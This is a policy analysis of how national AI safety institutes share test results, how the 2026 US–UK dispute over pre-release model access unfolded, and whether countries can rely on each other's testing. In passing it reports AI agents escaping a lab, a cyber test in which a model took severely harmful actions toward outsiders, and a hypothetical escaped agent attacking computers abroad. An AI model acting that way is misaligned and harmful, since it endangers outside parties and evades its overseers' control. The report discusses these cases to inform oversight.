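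Britain's agreement with Australia followed on 25 May 2026. The two institutes will share information about new capabilities and risks, do joint research and work on better testing methods. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* emphasises cyber-attacks and mentions exchanges of staff. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain will therefore probably provide most of the expertise at first, but it may gain more later, for example from a second team that can check its results.

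Neither government's published account of these agreements includes a commitment to provide access to unreleased models or warn about dangerous ones. The agreements are almost certainly not legally binding. Britain normally uses memoranda of understanding to record intentions without creating legal obligations, and the summary of the American agreement describes throughout what the institutes "intend" to do.

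Australia has published the full text of a similar agreement with Canada, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Each country pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice. They must settle any dispute by talking, and neither can take it to court. If Canada learned that Australia had withheld an important test result, it could complain but could not legally compel Australia to share it.

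Under the Canadian agreement, the two governments are to name the officials in charge within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days. These practical commitments may be more useful than a binding promise that nobody is assigned to carry out. An informal agreement is also quick to sign and easy to change, which suits institutes whose methods go out of date within months. But it depends on both governments continuing to want it, and the British–American agreement did not prevent the White House's request to developers in autumn 2026.

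### What institutes can share, and the risk in each case

Thurnherr proposes a way for Britain and the United States to decide what information to share with the rest of the network. Their institutes have the best access to frontier developers, so they hold most of the information that the others lack. Thurnherr considers whether a leak would expose a company's secrets, help someone build more powerful AI or endanger national security, and then sorts information into material to share by default, consider case by case, or withhold for now.

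| Information | Proposed treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| General testing standards and software such as Inspect | Share by default | Every institute may copy the same mistake |
| Detailed test methods | Case by case | Attackers could learn how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities |
| Test results, once the model is public | Case by case | The developer may cooperate less next time |
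| Test results before release | Keep out of the network | Commercial or foreign rivals could benefit from a leak |
| Access to an unreleased model | Keep out of the network | Someone could steal or misuse the model |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default | Little |
| Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep out of the network | Reports could reveal weaknesses that thieves can use |

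Sharing could also have drawbacks besides leaks. Preparing information for nine partners takes staff time, and a country that has announced a research plan may find it harder to change it. Thurnherr also warns against removing all duplication, because in a young science several teams should check an important result. The joint tests support this, because many of their failures came from faults in the tests themselves.

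The proposal's caution makes the network least useful when a warning would be most valuable. If a new model can break into hospital systems, Kenya's government would benefit most from hearing about it before release, while there is still time to prepare, but under the proposal it would have to wait. Thurnherr answers that Britain or the United States could still share such results privately with a trusted ally. This is a reasonable way to limit leaks, but it helps only the countries that already have close security ties with Britain or the United States.

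Thurnherr also points out that the balance would change if institutes gained legal powers over developers, because they would depend less on companies' trust. The EU's AI Office already has such powers, although the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. An American or British institute that relies on developers' goodwill has more to lose from upsetting a developer than from disappointing a foreign partner.

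An institute can share information about an incident more easily when it was itself responsible. The UK institute published its findings on its own July 2026 incident, so every other institute could learn from them without an agreement. When an incident happens inside a company, the company decides how much to reveal unless a law requires it to report.

### How contracts and secrecy limit sharing

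These limits would matter if, for example, the UK institute found two weeks before an American model's release that the model could plan an attack on a power grid, and Australia's institute wanted to know about the finding.

Before telling another country's institute what they found, the British testers would have to check their agreement with the developer. Britain and the United States have made a broad promise to share information, but even that applies only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If the contract allows only British officials to see results before release, the institute needs the company's permission to tell anyone else. The company may well agree to warn a close ally about a serious danger, but it may also want to fix the problem first.

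National security can restrict what institutes share, even when the developer agrees to share its score. An institute may have based its test on secret intelligence about how real attackers work, in which case the method would be classified. Britain and Australia can exchange such material through their intelligence partnership. The agreement between Australia and Canada does not authorise the sharing of classified information, so those two countries would also have to use other channels. Singapore and Kenya would have more difficulty because they are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

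Australia might therefore receive only a general warning to strengthen its grid, without the name of the model or the details of the test. The warning could help grid operators, but it would not let Australian testers check whether the British were right.

Institutes could avoid some of this delay by specifying in their access contracts with developers which foreign institutes may see a serious finding, and how soon. Developers would be more likely to accept this if those institutes faced legal penalties for leaks. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as biological and cyber test questions. This approach would work well for published reports, but urgent warnings often depend on those details.

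### The institutes' part in international standards

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization issue international standards through committees of national representatives, a process that usually takes years. Institutes do not issue these standards, but they contribute by working out which methods are good enough to standardise. A committee that wants to specify how to test a model can start from the network's guidance.

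The US centre has strongly influenced that guidance, although it did not join the last two network tests. The network's document builds on NIST's draft guidance on automated evaluations, and NIST noted that the points agreed in February reflected many of the centre's efforts. The hacking part of the agent test also used the centre's version of one set of exercises. A country can evidently shape common methods by publishing good drafts early, even if it leaves much of the joint testing to others.

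The members want standards for different reasons. The US centre's task is to help industry develop voluntary ones. In the EU, similar ideas already help enforce the law. NAAIMES points out that the code of practice for general-purpose models calls for evaluations to be valid and reproducible. One technical method could serve both purposes, so developers would not have to run two versions of the same test. But once a method helps decide whether a company has broken the law, companies have a much stronger reason to lobby over its details, and the institutes may find it harder to agree than they have so far.

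### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to promise each other more than the network requires. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he hoped for common principles and standards to secure the transparency and access governments need. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) describes Britain's proposed role as that of an honest broker.

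The plan had become more specific by 30 November. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026) reports that the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The last two would give national institutes a clear role, because someone has to receive the reports and carry out or supervise the checks.

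A G20 agreement would still be a political promise. The G20 has no court and no power to pass laws, so a government that ignored the agreement would risk only embarrassment. The business committee in the House of Commons has asked for evidence on a stronger option, an international convention, which is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. It could, for example, require each country to report serious incidents within a fixed time, or allow institutes to share dangerous findings despite a developer's contract. Countries would also have to agree on how to check compliance, and negotiating a treaty usually takes years.

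Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would address the worry that developers might avoid a country that regulates alone, but waiting for them lets any large G20 member delay British legislation by refusing to agree.

The United States seems likely to refuse at least part of the plan. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026), a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. That would leave oversight to each national government. In October, EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) contrasted the British plan with the White House's opposition to global governance of AI.

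American influence was visible when G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six agreed themes, beginning with policies that favour innovation. The themes include standards but not safety testing. The hosts praised "flexible policy frameworks" as a source of growth. Britain could build on the agreement about standards, but Britain itself will have to add nearly everything else in the Manchester Compact.

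### China's place

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but does not belong to the network of institutes, so the association that represents it abroad does not take part when the ten members compare methods. China is unlikely to be invited as long as the US centre regards countering authoritarian influence as part of the network's purpose.

The network's members can still study many Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, after their release. They cannot easily learn what Chinese testers find before release, or whether a Chinese company has had an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Members have no established way to hear about such an incident through the network.

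China belongs to the G20 but not to the network, so Britain's plan could include it. At the September meeting, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a broadly supported global system of AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China also wants countries to share AI research and keep models open, which could conflict with the business committee's concern about open-weight models.

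Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs both the United States and China to join. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. Since Washington opposes new global bodies and Beijing wants the UN in charge, the two are unlikely to accept the same institution. They might still promise to tell each other about serious incidents. Both would want to know if an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory and was attacking computers abroad, and each could name an existing office to receive these reports.

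## Whether one country's institute can stand in for another's

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week. For almost six weeks, it was unclear whether Britain would continue to get early access to new American models, and Britain had to rely on what American testers and companies chose to tell it.

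### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved US organisations because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers. The restriction explains why British companies could not use the model, but not why the UK institute could not test it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected US organisations at the time.

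Either of two changes over the summer could explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. The British cyber test in July had gone wrong, and Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations. The White House had also taken more control over who received cyber models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners receiving these models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic declined to comment when Politico asked about the British testers.

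On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of new models after a series of incidents. Kelly connects the request with the 22 September launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

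A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The British tests of Mythos 5 and Astra are consistent with that policy only if American agencies had finished with those models first or had made exceptions. According to the official, the two governments disagreed about who should test first, and Britain would be able to test later.

The order of testing matters a great deal when a launch date is fixed. If British testers have to wait until the US government has had a model for 30 days, the developer must either delay the launch or release the model before they have started. Both countries could test at the same time, since British testing would not stop American agencies from patching their own systems. The best reason for excluding British testers is the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, has warned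 that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But testers can work through an online interface without holding a copy of the model, which makes that risk much smaller.

The administration dropped the request in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had privately lobbied for the change. The Telegraph reported that the reversal also restored access to models from Google DeepMind. If so, Britain had lost access to those models even though DeepMind has its headquarters in London, presumably because its parent company is American. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

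The often-quoted 17 days is the time between the two news reports. If the institute received nothing between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, it went without access to that model for at least 40 days. By 23 October it had published test results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the loss of access was temporary. However, neither government has published the terms of the restored access, and the White House could make the same request again.

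### What Britain could learn in the meantime

British officials could still read the developer's own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Mythos 5.1 built complete working attacks in 222 of 410 attempts on flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In each attempt the model had both the flawed code and the patch that fixed it. Officials could learn from this that attackers with such a model could use a published patch to build an attack, so organisations should install patches faster.

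The system card also includes findings from METR, the private evaluator that the UK institute later asked to review its July incident. METR had 10 business days with the model and could see its reasoning. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. But most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, and it looked only at AI research, so its assessment would have been of little use to a British official worried about attacks on hospitals.

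Testing the public version would have been of limited help. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and anyone could use it from the first day, so British testers could study how well it wrote code or how often it misled people. But when the safeguards detect a cyber request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. A British team that ran its usual hacking tests on Fable 5.1 would mostly have been measuring the older model. To measure the new model's hacking ability, the team would have had to defeat the safeguards, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult.

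In April, by contrast, the institute itself tested an earlier model in the family. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* placed that model in a series of British tests going back to 2023 and found a clear improvement. Without access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could not extend this series or check whether Anthropic's scores matched its own.

The US government's results were the hardest to obtain. The American centre's safety reports had stopped, and the White House's testing framework was still secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the measures under discussion with companies were also secret. American officials may have warned Britain privately through the intelligence agencies. But if an MP had asked a minister in mid-September how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was, the minister could have quoted only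 the model's developer and the evaluator that the developer had chosen.

Britain also lost its chance to influence the product. According to Ticong, Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences. Testers can read a system card only after the model has been released.

### Six conditions for relying on another country's tests

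A country can safely rely on another country's institute for testing only if several conditions hold. The table gives a judgment on each condition for Britain relying on the United States, for the United States relying on Britain, and for a small country, such as Norway or Kenya, relying on either.

| Condition | Britain relying on the US | The US relying on Britain | A small country relying on either |
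|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to models | Yes for American models, though few staff to use it | Usually, but Washington can interrupt it | Yes, while its chosen tester has access |
| Comparable methods | Mostly | Mostly | Partly; weak on local languages |
| Disclosure of results | Poor | Fairly good | Poor before release, better afterwards |
| Shared priorities | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Trust in the tester's independence | Doubtful | Fairly good | Better for Britain than for the US |
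| Ability to act on a finding | Limited | Good | Very limited |

Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government can see their models first. But the American centre is much smaller than the British institute, and a government that receives a model for 30 days still needs people to test it. Britain has those people, but its access to models depends on American consent. UK AISI's April 2024 announcement of a partnership between the two institutes listed sharing access to models among the aims, but the White House still asked developers to withhold them.

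Comparable methods are hard to achieve, even when two skilled testers study the same model. After the July incident, Anthropic and the UK institute each used simulations to see how often Mythos 5.1 would do serious harm to outsiders. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. The UK institute counted attempts to deliver malicious code and found them in 1% of runs or fewer, down from 60%. Both found a large improvement, and both could be right, because they used different scenarios and counted different things. But a government that saw only the UK figure might think the problem had nearly gone, which Anthropic's figure would not suggest. A country that relies on someone else's test therefore needs to see the method as well as the result.

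Britain's main problem with American testing is how much the US discloses. The British institute publishes a good deal, so the US can learn from its work without asking. The US has some new information to share because, according to The Straits Times, its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The task force did not promise in that announcement to share the reports with allies.

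Both governments worry about cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, so their priorities overlap. They differ over whose systems to protect first, as the White House's stated reason showed. American testers would have little reason to check whether a model is unusually good at attacking software that only British hospitals use. A small country has the same problem with its language. In the network's joint tests, safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and neither British nor American testers are likely to check how a new model behaves in Icelandic.

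A tester's independence depends on what its government wants. The American centre has a duty to promote US interests, and three of its officials were due to move to the White House. President Trump has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to Butcher. Britain has weaker reasons to favour American companies, though its ministers want AI investment and its institute needs the companies' goodwill. A small country might reasonably trust the British institute more than the American centre. It could be more confident still when both reach the same finding about an American model, because Britain has less to gain from an error in the developer's favour.

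Finally, someone must be able to act on the test result. In June the US imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it can stop an American company from supplying a model abroad. The US therefore benefits when Britain finds a serious flaw. Anthropic studied its model's conduct in the British cyber test and can change how it trains its next model. Britain can patch its own systems and ask the developer for changes. A small country can do little except patch its systems, and it needs early warning to do that in time.

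Some small countries do useful work without testing models themselves. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian centre compared Anthropic's documentation with four of its earlier system cards and with those of OpenAI and Google, to assess how open the companies were and whether outsiders could verify their claims. Such a review needs only a few good readers. It can show that a developer has left something out of its documentation, but it cannot find a flaw that the developer missed.

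### How much a second tester adds: an invented example

In an invented example, two institutes test the same model, which has one dangerous flaw, and each has a 0.6 probability of finding it. The benefit of having both depends on whether they tend to miss the same kinds of flaws.

If their results are independent, the probability that both miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.84. If their results are perfectly correlated, they always succeed or fail together, so adding the second institute leaves the probability at 0.6.

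For cases in between, the probability that both institutes find the flaw is 0.6² + *r* × 0.6 × 0.4, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.48. Adding the two institutes' separate probabilities gives 1.2, but this double-counts the cases where both find the flaw, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1.2 − 0.48, or 0.72.

| Correlation | Both find it | Exactly one finds it | Neither finds it | At least one finds it |
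|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Sharing tools moves institutes down this table because it can lead them to make the same errors. If two institutes run the same test and the test's instructions name the wrong file, the model fails in both places and both reports understate its ability. Sharing prompts that don't suit the model has the same effect. But shared tools also make results comparable. If two institutes use the same software and marking rules and still get different scores, they can look for the cause in the model's settings or in chance. Without shared tools, they may not be able to tell whether their findings disagree.

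Institutes can get most of the benefits of both shared and separate testing by combining the two. For example, two institutes could both run Inspect, the British testing software, and agree on how to mark the answers, but keep their questions and attack methods separate. Inspect lets each institute write its own tasks, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the US. The two institutes would still miss some of the same flaws, because certain flaws are hard for anyone to find and a developer may give both teams the same limited access.

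A small institute that looks for flaws in unusual places may contribute more than one would expect from its budget. If a second tester has only a 0.3 probability of finding the flaw but works independently, the combined probability of finding it rises to 0.72 (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). A tester twice as likely to find the flaw, but whose results have a 0.5 correlation with the first tester's, raises it by the same amount.

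Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a second tester can also raise false alarms. The example also assumes that whichever institute finds the flaw tells the other. If the US finds it and keeps the result secret, Britain benefits only if the US or the developer acts on it.

### Lessons from aircraft, medicines and secure IT products

In other fields, governments accept one another's test results or approvals, an arrangement called mutual recognition. These arrangements took a long time to establish and have sometimes failed.

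Aviation has gone furthest in letting countries rely on each other's safety checks. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Later agreements let regulators rely on much of each other's detailed work on new aircraft. Regulators could do this because they had common technical rules, long accident records and plenty of experience working together.

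That trust later failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing, and other regulators largely relied on the FAA's work. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The EU's regulator was able to carry out its own review because it had kept its own engineers and the legal power to refuse approval. It allowed the aircraft back about two months after the FAA.

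Medicines regulators inspect factories separately from deciding whether to approve a drug. The EU and the US agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but the agreement had little effect for almost two decades because the two sides could not establish that their inspectors worked to equivalent standards. It began to work in 2017, after officials had spent years observing each other's inspection systems. National regulators have kept more control over drug approval. Since 2024 Britain's regulator has been able to rely on approvals by some trusted foreign regulators, but it still makes the final decision.

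The much older case of thalidomide shows why regulators are reluctant to give up that decision. The drug went on sale in West Germany and Britain in the late 1950s and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, would not approve it without better evidence, so it never went on general sale in the US. If the US had accepted the European judgment, many more children would have been harmed.

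The closest technical comparison is the Common Criteria, a set of rules for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Around 30 countries accept certificates issued under it. Approved laboratories test a defined product against written requirements, and member countries check each other's certification schemes. In 2014 the members reduced the depth of testing they would automatically recognise, except for product types where they had agreed detailed common requirements, because they wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce.

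In 2017, researchers found that a widely used type of Infineon chip generated weak encryption keys, even though chips with the flaw had passed demanding certification. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Every country that had accepted the original evaluation had accepted the same mistake.

AI testing lacks several things that made these arrangements work. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval to change a design, whereas an AI developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight. Aviation regulators agree on what counts as a pass, but no two governments have agreed on how dangerous a model may be. There is also only a short record of AI incidents to use in checking whether past tests predicted anything. The White House has been secretive about its testing framework, which would be a poor start for any system that depends on countries inspecting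 each other's work.

The British and American institutes could still copy the medicines regulators' first step by observing each other's evaluations and, once satisfied, accepting that the other's tests were done properly. Each government would decide for itself what the results meant. This would avoid much of the duplicated work without requiring the governments to agree on what is safe.

### Four ways to divide the work

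Some countries would be happy to rely on one strong tester, because skilled evaluators are scarce, developers would have to deal with only one team, and fewer people would handle secret models. Japan's institute originally planned to rely on its partners' evaluations for similar reasons. But a single tester would have no other to catch its mistakes, and only the American and British institutes are plausible candidates for testing frontier models. The US centre is small and under growing White House influence, while Washington can block the British institute's access to models.

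Institutes could also specialise. Britain might concentrate on cyber-attacks while Singapore and South Korea test agents in Asian languages. Language testing suits specialisation well because it needs native speakers more than secret access, and institutes can do much of it on public models. Specialisation is riskier for dangerous abilities. If the only institute that tests for biological weapons loses access for six weeks, nobody runs those tests in the meantime. Governments are also unlikely to let another country's institute run tests based on their own intelligence.

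Deliberate duplication costs more but protects against both problems. The 737 MAX, thalidomide and the different results for Mythos 5.1 are all good arguments for it. It makes sense for the few risks that could kill many people, as long as the second team does not just repeat the first team's work. For example, two institutes could agree that one would use automated attacks and the other human experts. For routine measurements, such as general knowledge, a second full test is usually a waste of money. In the invented example, two institutes with a correlation of 0.5 reach 0.72, so merging them would find more flaws if one institute with both budgets could reach 0.8. There is no evidence on whether two separate institutes or a merged one would find more in practice.

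The most ambitious option is an international body that would test models for all its members. Small countries would gain most, since it could include staff from Kenya as well as Britain. China might also accept its findings more readily than American ones. But the body would need the US government's consent to test American models, as Britain does now. The White House has said it will oppose new oversight bodies, so consent is unlikely soon.

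A body with a more limited role might be achievable. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its own aviation, but does not certify aircraft itself. An AI body could similarly audit the institutes' methods and security without handling any models. Small countries would then know which institutes' results to trust. The US would still have to let outsiders examine its centre, but that asks less of it than giving them access to an unreleased model.

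These options can be combined. According to UK AISI, Britain has agreements with the US and Australia, and it issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. A few capable institutes could test the worst risks twice and divide the rest among themselves, while others relied on their published work. The smallest countries would still get no early warnings unless the capable institutes agreed to provide them.

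### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the dispute that the UK institute can no longer assume it will have privileged access and should shift some of its effort towards work that does not depend on such access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri first suggest assurance, or independent checks that an AI system does what its supplier claims. The institute would help British companies become trusted testers, partly by making Inspect an industry standard. It would also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, where they think Britain needs domestic firms. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, could then certify firms that met those requirements. They cite a 2025 government roadmap that put the potential value of British assurance at almost £20 billion a year by 2030, given suitable government support. That estimate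 is hopeful, since the industry currently adds a little over £1 billion.

They also want the institute to do more research on verification, perhaps with the research funder ARIA, and especially on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They believe Britain could act as an honest broker on such technical questions because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. Better verification could also help with the problem of relying on foreign tests. Britain would have to take less on trust if it could confirm which model the Americans had tested and that they had run the tests as described.

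This work would be valuable even if Britain's access to American models were guaranteed, because early tests of a model cannot replace checks on the products built with it. Britain also does not need American approval to set conditions on what the state buys.

But assurance would not have replaced what Britain lost in September. A British testing company would have had no more access to Mythos 5.1 than the institute did, and checks on products begin after a model has gone on sale. The proposal's supporters also recognise the risk that the institute could spread its scarce technical staff too thinly. If it moved its best hackers to work on industry standards, it might be unable to make good use of any early access it had. The sensible version of the proposal would add the new work gradually and keep enough specialists ready to test an important model at short notice.

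### What statutory status changes

A British statute would not by itself have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. If an act had let the institute demand any model on sale in Britain, Anthropic could have replied that Mythos 5.1 was on sale only to US organisations. But Fable 5.1 has the same weights and was available for general use, so an act that covered the underlying model, whatever the product's name, could have reached Mythos 5.1 through its public version.

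Anthropic would then have faced a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from its own government. The duty might have helped the company refuse the White House, because a company has a stronger reason to keep a legal commitment than a voluntary one. That advantage would have disappeared if Washington had turned the request into a binding export restriction, as it did with the earlier models in June. The company would then almost certainly have obeyed American law, and Britain could have punished it by blocking its products. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, fears losing models altogether in this kind of standoff.

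The European Union has more leverage. Its AI Office can demand access and impose large fines, and Anthropic names an Irish subsidiary as the official provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so the Commission can send a demand to a company within its jurisdiction. But it could not take a model from a server in the US, and it has not yet shown that it would fine an American developer for following White House instructions.

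An American statute could help Britain more than a British one. Congress could require the US centre to pass serious findings to named allies within a fixed time, or bar officials from informally discouraging developers from working with those allies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do neither, since it only permits the centre to share information with foreign institutes. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act might leave Britain worse off, because it would keep companies' confidential material within the centre.

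The same reasoning applies when another country considers relying on Britain's institute. A partner wants to know that the institute will exist in five years, that ministers cannot quietly change its findings, and that its staff will keep secrets. A good statute can help with all three. Legal penalties for leaks might also make developers more willing to let one institute share results with another.

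Legal status is a poor guide to how good a tester is. The FAA had a firm statutory basis when it certified the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. South Korea's institute also has a statutory basis, but its six technical testers could not take over Britain's work. A country that needed a model tested this month would do better to ask the British institute, despite its weaker legal position. A statute can also make a partner less useful if it restricts which countries may receive information, as the British cyber bill does.

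If Parliament does legislate, it could help other countries by requiring the institute to warn partner institutes about a severe danger in any model available to their citizens. A minister could still refuse, for example to protect relations with Washington, but would have to give written reasons.
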